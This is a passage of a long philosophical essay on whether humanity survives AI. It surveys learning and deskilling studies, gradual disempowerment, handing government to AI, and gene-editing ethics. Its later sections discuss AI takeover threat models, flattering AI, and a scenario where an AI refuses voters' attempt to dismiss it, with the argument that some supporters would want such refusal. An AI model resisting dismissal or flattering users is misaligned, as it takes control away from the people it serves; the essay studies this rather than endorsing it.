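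Reliance on a technology is worrying when the ability it replaces wouldn't return without it, nobody else has that ability, and people who understood the loss would not accept it. Writing meets only the first condition. People who stopped writing would not automatically gain a trained memory, but some people still memorise long texts, and nearly everyone prefers to be literate.

### Learning with AI and without it

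Most of the recent experiments apply only the first test, and only over minutes or weeks. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with about a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students who used the standard GPT-4 got 48% more practice problems right than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students who used the hint version got 127% more practice problems right than those without AI, and did as well as them on the exam.

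Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults fraction problems to solve. Half had an AI model in a sidebar, which disappeared without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, with 305 people in the final sample, the AI group solved 57% of those three and the others solved 74%. The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated this gap. They fixed the flaw in a second experiment with 585 people, where the AI group solved 71% and the others solved 77%.

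Some of the AI group may have stopped trying, since participants earned the same however many problems they solved, and nobody forgets how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues think something like this happened, and argue that using AI leads people to expect instant answers. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the kind of person who asks for hints may explain part of the difference.

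In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI for this took a test without it straight afterwards and scored about 7 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56%. A week later the advantage was about 4 points, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. Some of the AI group broke the rules on the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the original gain. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a middling student past about 7 or 8 in every 100 classmates.

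Their explanation fits the school essay. In their model, writing produces both the essay and some knowledge. A student who asks AI to explain things learns more from her reading, but one who has it write the essay loses the knowledge writing would have given her. Among students who used AI, about six in ten only worked with it, and about one in ten only had it do the work for them. Those who only had it do the work handed in much better essays than students without AI, but they had no advantage a week later when they wrote alone.

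The experiment kept nearly everyone at their desks for the same length of time, but students at home can choose how long to work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths program that millions of American students use. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they can't. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students and 31% among high school students, but hardly changed among ten-year-olds. The drop disappeared when a supervisor was watching.

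On supervised questions that tested what students had retained, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a student with a 70% chance of answering correctly, that would mean a drop to about 64%. The estimate rests on about 6,700 answers, and the fall in odds could be as small as 2% or as large as 44%. Nobody recorded which students had used AI. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and FutureEd cautions that the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

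These results can all be true, because AI can help people learn more from each minute of study while also tempting them to study less. Which effect is larger depends on the student and whether anyone supervises them.

Other results are just as mixed. *Brainrot* (2026), an article that warns about deskilling, describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 programmers had to learn something new. Those with AI understood it less well and weren't much faster. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and how much they had reasoned for themselves seemed to matter more than how often they had asked. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped at the time and had no detectable effect afterwards.

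### Doctors after AI

The students hadn't yet acquired the skill, so these studies are mostly about failing to learn. Researchers need to study experts to find out whether AI wears away a skill people already have.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers looked only at the 1,443 examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

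If the AI caused this fall, people could die as a result. But Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), summarising the criticisms, points out that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination also didn't fall, which would be surprising if the doctors had become worse at finding them.

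Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of the same worry in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows their results beside the Polish ones. The Norwegian study counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a different measure from the Polish study's, so only changes along a row are comparable.

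| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the doctors had neither lost nor gained skill. The study is too small to exclude a modest loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a true fall to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain their different results.

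Even with AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the AI made up for only part of a loss of skill. A change in the patients would also explain the drop. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but not for everything else that might have changed when the waiting lists moved.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Aviation has a longer history with automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulator by hand. Although the pilots rarely practised flying this way, they mostly controlled the aircraft well. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what had gone wrong. If the same is true in other fields, we should expect people's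 thinking skills to fade before their manual ones.

Some experts get better at their work after AI enters their field. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior lawyers. Go is a clearer case because professionals have to play without help. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that players' moves were better and more original after a program beat the world's best players.

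### Writing the same thing

Getting ideas from AI may improve each person's work while making different people's work more alike. In a 2024 study, Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Readers thought the stories by people who could get ideas from GPT-4 were better, but those stories also resembled each other more.

According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who write with AI tend to converge in style even when their chatbots come from different companies. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which language models left the content much the same but made the writing simpler and more uniform. In another comparison, which used 2,200 college admissions essays, each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. GPT-4 wrote its essays alone, however, and *Does AI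 Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most of this research compares machine writing with human writing and leaves out people who write with AI's help.

Contractor and Reyes did study such people, and found no sign that AI made their essays more alike. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between essays was 0.788 for students without AI, and access to AI changed this by only 0.003. The students answered open-ended questions on a subject they had just read about, which may leave less room for a chatbot to give everyone the same idea.

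Even where people's writing does converge, they haven't necessarily lost an ability. *The convergence paradox* points out that sameness is a property of a set of texts, not of anyone's mind. Each of the 300 storytellers could presumably still write a strange story on her own. The question is whether people keep writing alike after they stop using AI. Contractor and Reyes's students no longer did a week later, but they had used it for only half an hour. Longer exposure may have a lasting effect, since researchers have found that people's speech now includes more of the words that chatbots use often.

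This loss of variety would matter most to someone who thinks of humanity as a community that passes things on, because a community whose members all say the same thing has less to pass on, even if each says it well.

### Artificial company

People may also let chatbots replace some of their relationships. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned each person to chat by text or with one of two kinds of voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Those who chose to use the chatbot most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But lonely people may use chatbots more, and the study had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell how much of this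 the chatbot caused.

More encouragingly, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching videos did. The benefit lasted through a week of daily use.

A housebound ninety-year-old who has outlived her friends might gain a great deal from such a companion. The worry about losing skills concerns younger people. Friendship takes practice at waiting, apologising and listening to dull stories, and a companion that never gets bored or needs anything offers no such practice. In 2015 Vallor wrote about "moral deskilling", in which people lose moral skills because machines leave them no occasion to use them. Neither of the companion studies measured such skills. To do so, researchers would have to take the companions away and see how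 well their owners got on with other people.

### From a lost skill to a lost capacity

People who let AI do a task often learn less from the task, and some give up more easily right afterwards. Whether experts lose existing skills is uncertain, and the better of the two colonoscopy studies found no loss. None of the experiments shows that anyone became unable to learn.

These studies also can't rule it out, because most lasted less than an hour and people may end up using AI for sixty years. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy on new questions, just after using AI, fell from week to week. The study had no comparison group without AI, so the participants may just have been getting tired of taking part.

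A species can also keep an ability that many of its members have lost. Most people in rich countries can't grow enough food to live on, and millions would starve if farmers forgot how, but farmers teach their children and students. If a billion people could no longer write a clear paragraph while a few million still could, this would be a great loss to the billion, but humanity would still have the ability and could teach it again.

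Gregory Stock, in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, imagines how this reserve could run out. A superintelligent AI that wanted to be rid of us would spend a century doing everything we asked, from cooking our dinners to running the power grid, and then switch itself off. Stock doesn't expect this to happen, but a long enough power cut would have the same effect. How many people survived would depend on how many could still do things for themselves and how quickly they could teach the others.

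### How we would know

To tell whether we are heading towards *Dependent humans*, we would need to test people without their tools, using the same tests, for decades. Norway has something close to this, because its army has long tested nearly all young men. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and then fell. Younger brothers did worse than older ones in the same family, so a change in which families have children can't explain the fall. The fall also began long before chatbots, so we could easily blame AI for a decline that started without it. To separate AI's effect from other causes, researchers would need to compare people of the same age who grew up with different amounts of AI, preferably for an accidental reason such as when it reached their town.

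Falling scores alone would show only that people were out of practice. How long they take to relearn the skill is a more telling measure. If adults who had relied on AI since childhood could catch up after a few months of teaching, they would have lacked only practice, like the pianist. If they took far longer than beginners used to, or never caught up, that would be the first real sign that they had lost something deeper than practice.

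We would also have to count the people who can still practice a skill unaided and, above all, the people learning it from them. If 10,000 people have a skill and each generation trains half as many successors, about 310 will have it after five generations. They might all be superb, so testing them would show no decline. Similarly, linguists worry about a language when children stop learning it, even if plenty of adults still speak it perfectly.

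Even then, the loss of one skill would not mean that *dependent humans* were coming about. In the last century people became worse at mental arithmetic and handwriting, but many more of them learned statistics and foreign languages. *Dependent humans* would be coming about if people's ability to reason, make things and cooperate unaided were all declining together, if relearning these skills was getting slower, and if people were not acquiring other abilities in their place.

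## If humans live on but no longer steer their future, has humanity survived?

People could keep every skill they have today and still lose their say over what happens to them. For example, the residents of a town might read, argue, farm and play the violin as well as people do now, while AI systems run the council, the courts and every business, and the residents' wishes have no effect on what those systems do. Tests of the residents' abilities would not reveal this loss. In *Dependent humans*, people have lost both their abilities and their power to govern themselves. They could lose that power first, and perhaps quite quickly, since it takes much longer to forget how to read than to lose a job or a vote.

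### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their future if AI just keeps getting better at the things they do. In most stories about losing control of AI, one system seizes power or many conspire, but Kulveit and colleagues think neither is necessary.

*Gradual Disempowerment* begins by explaining why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Kindness is one reason, but these institutions also need people. A factory owner has to pay her workers or they will leave. A king needs soldiers and taxpayers, and an elected government needs votes. A religion that told its followers to stop eating would soon have none. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical commentary on the paper, praises the point that, until now, customs and beliefs have had to leave people productive,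 and therefore alive.

AI could take over most of what institutions need people for. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version of the paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, mentions work, decisions, art and even companionship. Competition speeds the change. If one company replaces its staff with cheaper machines, its rivals have to follow or go out of business, even if their managers would rather employ people. Governments face similar pressure because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

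An institution that can do without people has less reason to look after them, and when people lose influence in one area, they lose it faster in others. People without wages have less money to put into politics. A government that ignores them has little reason to stop companies from replacing the workers who are left. If machines make most of the culture, everyone may come to believe that this is how things should be. At first, people might grow richer while their share of influence shrank. In the worst case, they could no longer secure even what they need to live. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) quotes Kulveit and colleagues' comparison of people who have lost their influence to "cattle in an industrial farm".

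### When a government no longer needs taxes on wages

Suppose a country has an income of 1,000 billion a year. Workers receive 600 billion of it as wages, and the owners of land, machines and companies receive the rest. The government taxes all income at 30%. Then AI triples the country's income, but wages fall to 150 billion because machines do most of the work.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
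| National income | 1,000 billion | 3,000 billion |
| Tax on wages | 180 billion | 45 billion |
| Tax on other income | 120 billion | 855 billion |
| Share of revenue lost if half the workers strike for a year | 30% | 2.5% |

The last row counts only the tax on the strikers' wages. Before AI, the true loss from a strike would be larger, because most machines stand idle without workers. With AI, the government is three times as rich and could treat its citizens better than ever, but it would also lose little by ignoring them.

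The government's reasons for running schools also change. Suppose that educating a child costs 100,000 and used to raise her lifetime earnings by 500,000. The government got 150,000 of that back in tax, so schools paid for themselves. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to 100,000, the government gets back 30,000 and loses 70,000 on every child. A finance minister who cares about children will still pay. But the companies that own the AI now supply most of the revenue, and they may want the money spent on power stations and threaten to move abroad otherwise. A neighbouring country that closes its schools may also gain an economic advantage. Suppose the government gives in and cuts schooling. Forty years later, voters know less about politics than their grandparents did, and they ask the companies' AI systems how to vote.

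*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares governments of this kind with rentier states, which live on oil or other natural wealth instead of their citizens' work. Norway complicates the comparison because it has a great deal of oil and also looks after its citizens very well. However, it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still collects a lot of tax from workers. Good institutions can apparently survive a large unearned income if they are strong before it arrives, but Norway's example doesn't show whether they would last in a country that needed nobody's work.

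The paper proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. The tax would apply to tokens, the small pieces of text that companies count to measure how much a language model reads and writes. Acting early makes sense, but while the tax could pay for people's needs, it wouldn't restore their bargaining power, because the money still wouldn't come from their work.

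### Owners and voters

People have sources of influence besides their labour. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that when wages disappear, the income goes to the machines' owners, who are human. They can have AI invest their money. If AI systems one day earned wages, companies could copy them so easily that competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the computers. If the wages stayed high, governments could tax away more than half. Kulveit and colleagues explain why people would stop earning but say much less about why machines would own things.

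Bales makes a related point about sudden takeovers in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Even if AI systems gained enormous power, that alone wouldn't show that humans would lose theirs. A surgeon, for example, can become more skilful without making her patients weaker.

The argument from ownership is a good reply to the claim that *everyone* would lose power, but it won't reassure people who own very little. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could end up with a small group of owners, executives and officials, and doubts only that this group would lose control in turn. Its leading members might number a few dozen, could get truthful advice from AI, and would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes bargains easier to keep. The commentary guesses that a world in which all humans lose power, even though engineers have learned to make AI do what people intend,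 is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It describes itself as rough notes, but the reasoning behind the guess is sound.

Property and votes also depend on someone enforcing them. A share in a company is worth something because a court will uphold it, and an election matters because an incumbent who loses leaves office. If officials no longer need ordinary people, they have one less reason to respect their property or votes. Large owners are safer because the government depends on their companies for revenue.

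### Would people notice, and fight back?

Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of the conflict. In their account, every feedback loop makes things worse and the public just watches. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička expects the next workers who lose their jobs to organise better, because many of them are highly skilled. He also expects countries to respond differently. Europe's labour protections might soften the shock, and China's Communist Party might hold AI back for its own reasons.

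The machine-breakers mostly failed, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was short-lived. Strikes work by withholding labour, so a strike by people whose work nobody needs is only a demonstration. A crowd could still attack data centres, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to cope with crowds. Unless all countries agreed to hold back, those that did would have to compete with those that didn't. Resistance therefore seems most likely to work early, while institutions still need the people resisting.

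That requires people to object early. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that they may not, because losing influence over culture is harder to notice than losing a job. Culture shapes what people want, so when AI changes a culture, people judge the change by standards it has already altered. A grandmother might think it monstrous to let a machine choose her grandson's wife, while he can't see why anyone would leave such a decision to chance.

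This argument is hard to disprove because people's contentment counts as evidence for it. Ordinary cultural change also changes what people want, and hardly anyone today regrets that we no longer want to fight duels. To show that AI had captured a culture, someone would have to show that people would reject the change if they understood how it came about.

Honest AI advisers could help with that, but people would have to choose them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how this might go wrong. In its scenario, AI systems do roughly what their users want, and companies sell AI that flatters users and plays down distant dangers because customers prefer it. A minority insists on the truth, but everyone else takes its warnings as an insult. The minority is also reluctant to use AI to make money, so its share of the world's wealth shrinks. The commentary argues that such half-reliable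 AI would be unlikely to last, because millions of AI systems, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, would be working to improve it. But somebody would have to ask them to do this, and there would have to be a way to tell whether they had succeeded.

### Did people ever steer?

Humanity may never have controlled its future, in which case it has no control to lose. Most people who have ever lived had no vote, and nobody planned the Industrial Revolution.

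Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argues that even people with little formal power have some leverage, because the system depends on their work. Medieval peasants couldn't dismiss their lords, but after the Black Death killed much of England's workforce, the survivors demanded higher wages, and many got them despite a law against it. People would lose even this limited power to resist their rulers if nobody needed their work.

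Rulers have also always been human. Even the worst of them grew old and relied on helpers who might desert. If a hundred owners controlled all the AI, humans would still be steering in the sense that humans gave the orders. The other eight billion people would have lost their leverage and might not care much whether the orders came from a person or a machine. So "humanity no longer steers its future" can mean that no human does, or that most humans have no influence on whoever does. The arguments for expecting the second outcome are much better.

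### One name for three endings

Some philosophers would say that humanity has not survived if it no longer steers its future. Sauchelli reports that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) define "existential risk" as the risk that humanity does not survive, and that they count "extinction, near-extinction, and loss of autonomy" as ways of not surviving.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. In human extinction, no member of *Homo sapiens* is left. In irreversible civilizational collapse, people may still be alive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilization. In permanent human disempowerment, people may be numerous and rich, but they have lost their influence over civilization's direction and any realistic way to regain it. Using machines for a task doesn't count as disempowerment,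 and neither does a temporary loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify how widely people must share influence, so their definition doesn't settle the case of the hundred owners.

They still regard all three as existential outcomes, so they disagree with Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne more about what to call disempowerment than about how bad it is. Using a single name has some merit, because it prevents anyone from claiming success just because nobody died and reminds people that each outcome might close off most of what humanity could have become.

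But the three need different evidence. Anyone arguing that AI could kill everybody has to explain how it would reach people on remote islands and in mountain villages, while anyone arguing that it could disempower everybody has to explain why people could never recover their influence, even over centuries. News that AI has taken over office work might be weak evidence for disempowerment, but it is hardly any evidence for extinction.

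Calling both extinction and permanent disempowerment "not surviving" can also hide a trade-off between them. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% and the chance of permanent disempowerment is another 10%. A proposed treaty would have a carefully tested AI govern the world, which would cut the chance of extinction to 2% but raise the chance of disempowerment to 60%. Anyone who simply weighs these two risks, and thinks extinction is more than about six times as bad as disempowerment, should support the treaty, even though it raises the chance of "not surviving" from 20% to 62%.

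"Not surviving" is also an odd description of people who are alive. Poland's neighbours divided up the last of the country in 1795, and it did not regain full independence until 1918. Losing self-government was a disaster for the Poles, but they survived it, so their descendants could win the country back. Ines and Tom would both say that humanity had survived disempowerment, since the species and the family line go on. Someone who thinks of humanity as a community that governs itself could disagree, but would still need another way to describe the billions of people still alive.

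### A kind and competent government

Some people in the AI industry apparently hope for something like that treaty. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes talking with a man who builds AI at a big company and expects a superintelligent AI to rule us permanently. He told her he didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other option, and that it was "still much better" than his greatest fear, that we might all die. Teslo writes that many people in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes.

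This is thin evidence about what AI developers think, because Teslo had lived in the city for three weeks when she published her article in November 2026, and she doesn't name the man or say how many people she spoke to. But his reasoning is easy to follow. Like someone who signs the treaty, he would rather lose control than die, and he sounds more resigned than enthusiastic.

Others see more in handing control to AI than an escape from death. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who says that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned with them, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and warns that it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand control to AI that was better in every way. It compares keeping humans in charge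 with letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

An essay published by the research organisation Forethought argues that people in every earlier century held some beliefs that now seem appalling, and that some of ours will probably seem appalling too. An AI that enforced today's beliefs might make our mistakes permanent. The essay concludes that if we hand over control at all, we should hand it to AIs that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when these differ greatly from what people do now.

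The public might not see a well-meaning AI government as kind. An AI that did what people now want would repeat their errors, but one that followed its own reasoning might abolish meat or inherited wealth. It might be right to do so, but many of its subjects would feel that an occupying power had taken over.

Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and how most of humanity would consent to it. Suppose both problems were solved. The AI has passed every test, a large majority has voted for it, and a century later everyone is healthy, busy and free to live as they like. Have they lost anything?

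In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that people are badly mistaken in the common opinion that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He thought people who never decide anything together become passive, and that their mental abilities decline as they lose responsibilities. But this objection is a prediction about effects that a competent AI might prevent, perhaps by leaving people plenty of towns, clubs and orchestras to run.

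The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason that doesn't depend on effects. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. People under the AI would also be living by permission. The risk of bad treatment is only part of what is wrong with having a master, so the problem would remain even if the AI, unlike a human master, would never lose its temper. A woman of forty might feel that her life was not quite hers if her wise and loving parents could overrule any decision she made, even if they never did.

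Self-government also lets people achieve things together. A nation that abolishes slavery after decades of argument has achieved something that a nation whose ruler abolishes it has not. But the slaves would have preferred that the ruler abolish it, if he did so sooner. People who value self-government for its own sake have to admit that others often suffer for its mistakes.

The definitions of humanity don't clearly count this outcome as an ending. On Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity survives unless flourishing requires self-rule. Ord uses "humanity" broadly enough to include an AI if it is a moral agent that we gave rise to. Humanity would then still be steering its future, even though no *Homo sapiens* had any say in it. This is unlikely to satisfy anyone worried about losing control to AI.

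Whether humanity still governs itself depends largely on whether people could dismiss the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki note that we routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the arrangement, and they think the existential danger begins when we permanently lose that power. Suppose 60% of people vote to end the AI's rule, and the AI correctly predicts that a war will follow and kill ten million people. If it steps down anyway, humanity has been governing itself all along, with the AI serving as a very capable civil service. If it refuses, humanity no longer governs itself, even though the AI may be acting kindly.

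People who want to hand control to an AI because humans make terrible decisions should want it to refuse if voters try to dismiss it, since that vote is the sort of decision they had in mind. An AI that would obey the vote offers its supporters less safety than they hoped for. The right to dismiss the AI would also be of little use if, as *Memetic Capture* warns, a century of its schools, films and advice had left nobody able to imagine wanting to use it.

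## Who may decide which changes count as a loss?

If people raised under an AI's rule said they had lost nothing, we would learn little from their answer. The same difficulty arises with enhancement and uploading. We usually decide whether a change is a loss by asking the people who live with it, but in all three cases, either those people can't answer yet or their answers would be poor evidence.

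### Why we can't just ask those affected

Suppose a country votes this year on whether to allow heritable gene editing. The people with the most at stake may be those living in 2300, who can't vote because they don't exist yet.

We could try to work out what future people would say, but the decision may also determine which people will exist, as climate policy does. Suppose a couple wait two years to have a child, until a clinic can edit out the need for more than four hours' sleep. If their daughter hates lying awake at three in the morning, she can't complain that they should have left her as she was, because without the wait they would have had a different child. Asking whether she consents to their decision comes close to asking whether she is glad to be alive, and she may well be glad even if the edit was a mistake.

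People may also approve of a change because of what it did to them. If doctors found a way to remove grief, people a few generations later would read our elegies much as we read accounts of smallpox, and would vote overwhelmingly against bringing grief back. But they would never have felt grief, and feeling it might have shown them what it was for. We aren't neutral either, since we may defend grief only because we can't imagine loving anyone without it. Even a woman who had the treatment at fifty, and could remember grief, would be judging it with feelings the treatment had changed.

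Consent is still useful, because we can ask whether anyone, whatever their values, would object to a change. For example, hardly anybody would object to being spared a disease that kills small children.

### Habermas on designed children

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas uses that test to separate curing from enhancing. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he worries about "a liberal eugenics regulated by supply and demand", in which parents buy traits for their children without any government breeding program. He thinks this could damage a child's standing as a free person even if the genes worked perfectly.

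*Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2015) separates two arguments in Habermas's book, one of which concerns expectations. Suppose parents choose genes for perfect pitch because they would like a musician in the family, but their daughter wants to be a vet. She can refuse to play, but she still has the genes they chose, and Habermas thinks this ties her to other people's "irreversible" intentions. She may feel less free to refuse than a rebellious teenager whose genes nobody chose.

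The other argument would apply even if she loved music. Parents, teachers and neighbours shape everyone's character. According to Habermas, a person can still see her life as her own because she can think of herself as someone who existed before other people began to shape her. Her birth gives her this starting point, since nobody chose her genes. If her parents chose them, other people's purposes shaped her from the start, and she can't see herself as the sole author of her life. She and her parents also can't regard each other quite as equals, because they designed her and she could never have designed them.

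An obvious reply is that nobody is the sole author of her life. Parents choose their children's language, school and often religion without asking them. Sorgner (2015), in *The Future of Education*, argues that education and genetic enhancement are alike in structure, so anyone who approves of one has reason to approve of the other. Habermas answers that a child can contest her upbringing in a way she can't contest her genes. If her parents insist on piano lessons, they have to say why, and she can object.

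That difference is smaller than it looks. Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature* objects that upbringing physically shapes an infant's brain, so it isn't true that we can revise our upbringing but not our genes. For example, nobody can decide to stop understanding her first language. A daughter whose genes were edited could argue with her parents about their reasons, just as she could about the piano lessons. She couldn't undo the edit, as with much of her upbringing.

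Habermas has a better answer to the objection that chance also shapes people without their consent. A man who is short by chance may resent his height, but it wasn't part of anyone's plan for him. Habermas is concerned with whose purposes shaped a person, and he says explicitly that he doesn't assume our genes settle our lives. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, similarly argues that critics who accuse him of exaggerating the power of genes have misread him as making a point about empirical conditions.

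But if the purposes are what matter, Habermas's exception for medicine becomes harder to defend. He lets parents edit out an evil that is "likely to be rejected by all", because we can presume the child's consent. Yet a child whose parents removed a fatal disease doesn't have genes that came by chance alone. As *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* points out, the argument from birth seems to imply that she can't see herself as the author of her life either, which is hard to believe. Habermas could say that health isn't a purpose other people impose on her. That answer works for a fatal disease but not for deafness, which some deaf parents don't regard as an affliction.

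McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, thinks worries like these resonate with many people but don't justify a ban. They do give parents a reason not to treat a child as a project, whether through genes or piano lessons. These worries are less help with *Edited descendants*. If people stopped editing after fifty generations, the next child would get her genes from the ordinary shuffling of her parents'. Nobody would have picked them, so she could be the author of her life as much as anyone is now, but Ines would still say that the species had gone.

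### What the law forbids

Lawmakers have restricted one way of changing people, altering the genome, but have mostly avoided deciding which changes are losses. The Council of Europe adopted the Oviedo Convention, a treaty on medicine and human rights, in 1997. Article 13 lets doctors alter a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if their aim is "not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". The treaty's explanatory notes, quoted in *Germline engineering and human rights*, warn that misuse of genetics may endanger "the species itself".

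The article is stricter than Habermas, because it forbids parents to edit a lethal disease out of their family line even though almost everyone would presume the child's consent. It is also narrower than the worry about the species. It refers to the doctor's aim, so a cancer drug that happens to damage a patient's sperm doesn't violate it. Neither does choosing among embryos, because that modifies nobody's genome.

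The Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies* describes the convention as the only legally binding international instrument on human rights in biomedicine. It binds only the states that ratify it. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counts 29 such states as of January 2020, and more than 50 countries with laws or regulations against heritable editing. The United States and China are not parties. Germany and the United Kingdom are not parties either, but their own laws forbid heritable editing, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* notes. In June 2021 the Council of Europe's bioethics committee reconsidered Article 13 in light of newer editing tools and decided not to change it.

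In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) drafted a global treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. It would require countries to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one carrying deliberate inheritable changes. Countries that joined could not exempt themselves from any part of it. Annas and his colleagues intend the treaty to protect human rights as well as the species, because they believe these rights rest on our common humanity.

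A clone has the genes of a human who already exists, so cloning would not by itself create a new species. Annas and his colleagues include cloning because it fixes a child's genes in advance, which is close to Habermas's objection. They accept that cloning might one day save humanity if a catastrophe made everyone sterile. No country has adopted their draft, so it is not binding.

Neither text covers uploads or AI successors, because uploads have no genome and machines are not born. A separate Council of Europe convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it doesn't address whether machines may take humanity's place. No treaty in force in 2026 appears to address that question. Ordinary law would cover some cases. A scan that destroyed the patient's brain would probably count as killing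 in most countries, though a follower of Parfit might disagree. But in *AI successors* the last humans die peacefully without having had children, and no law obliges anyone to have children.

### What people say when someone asks them

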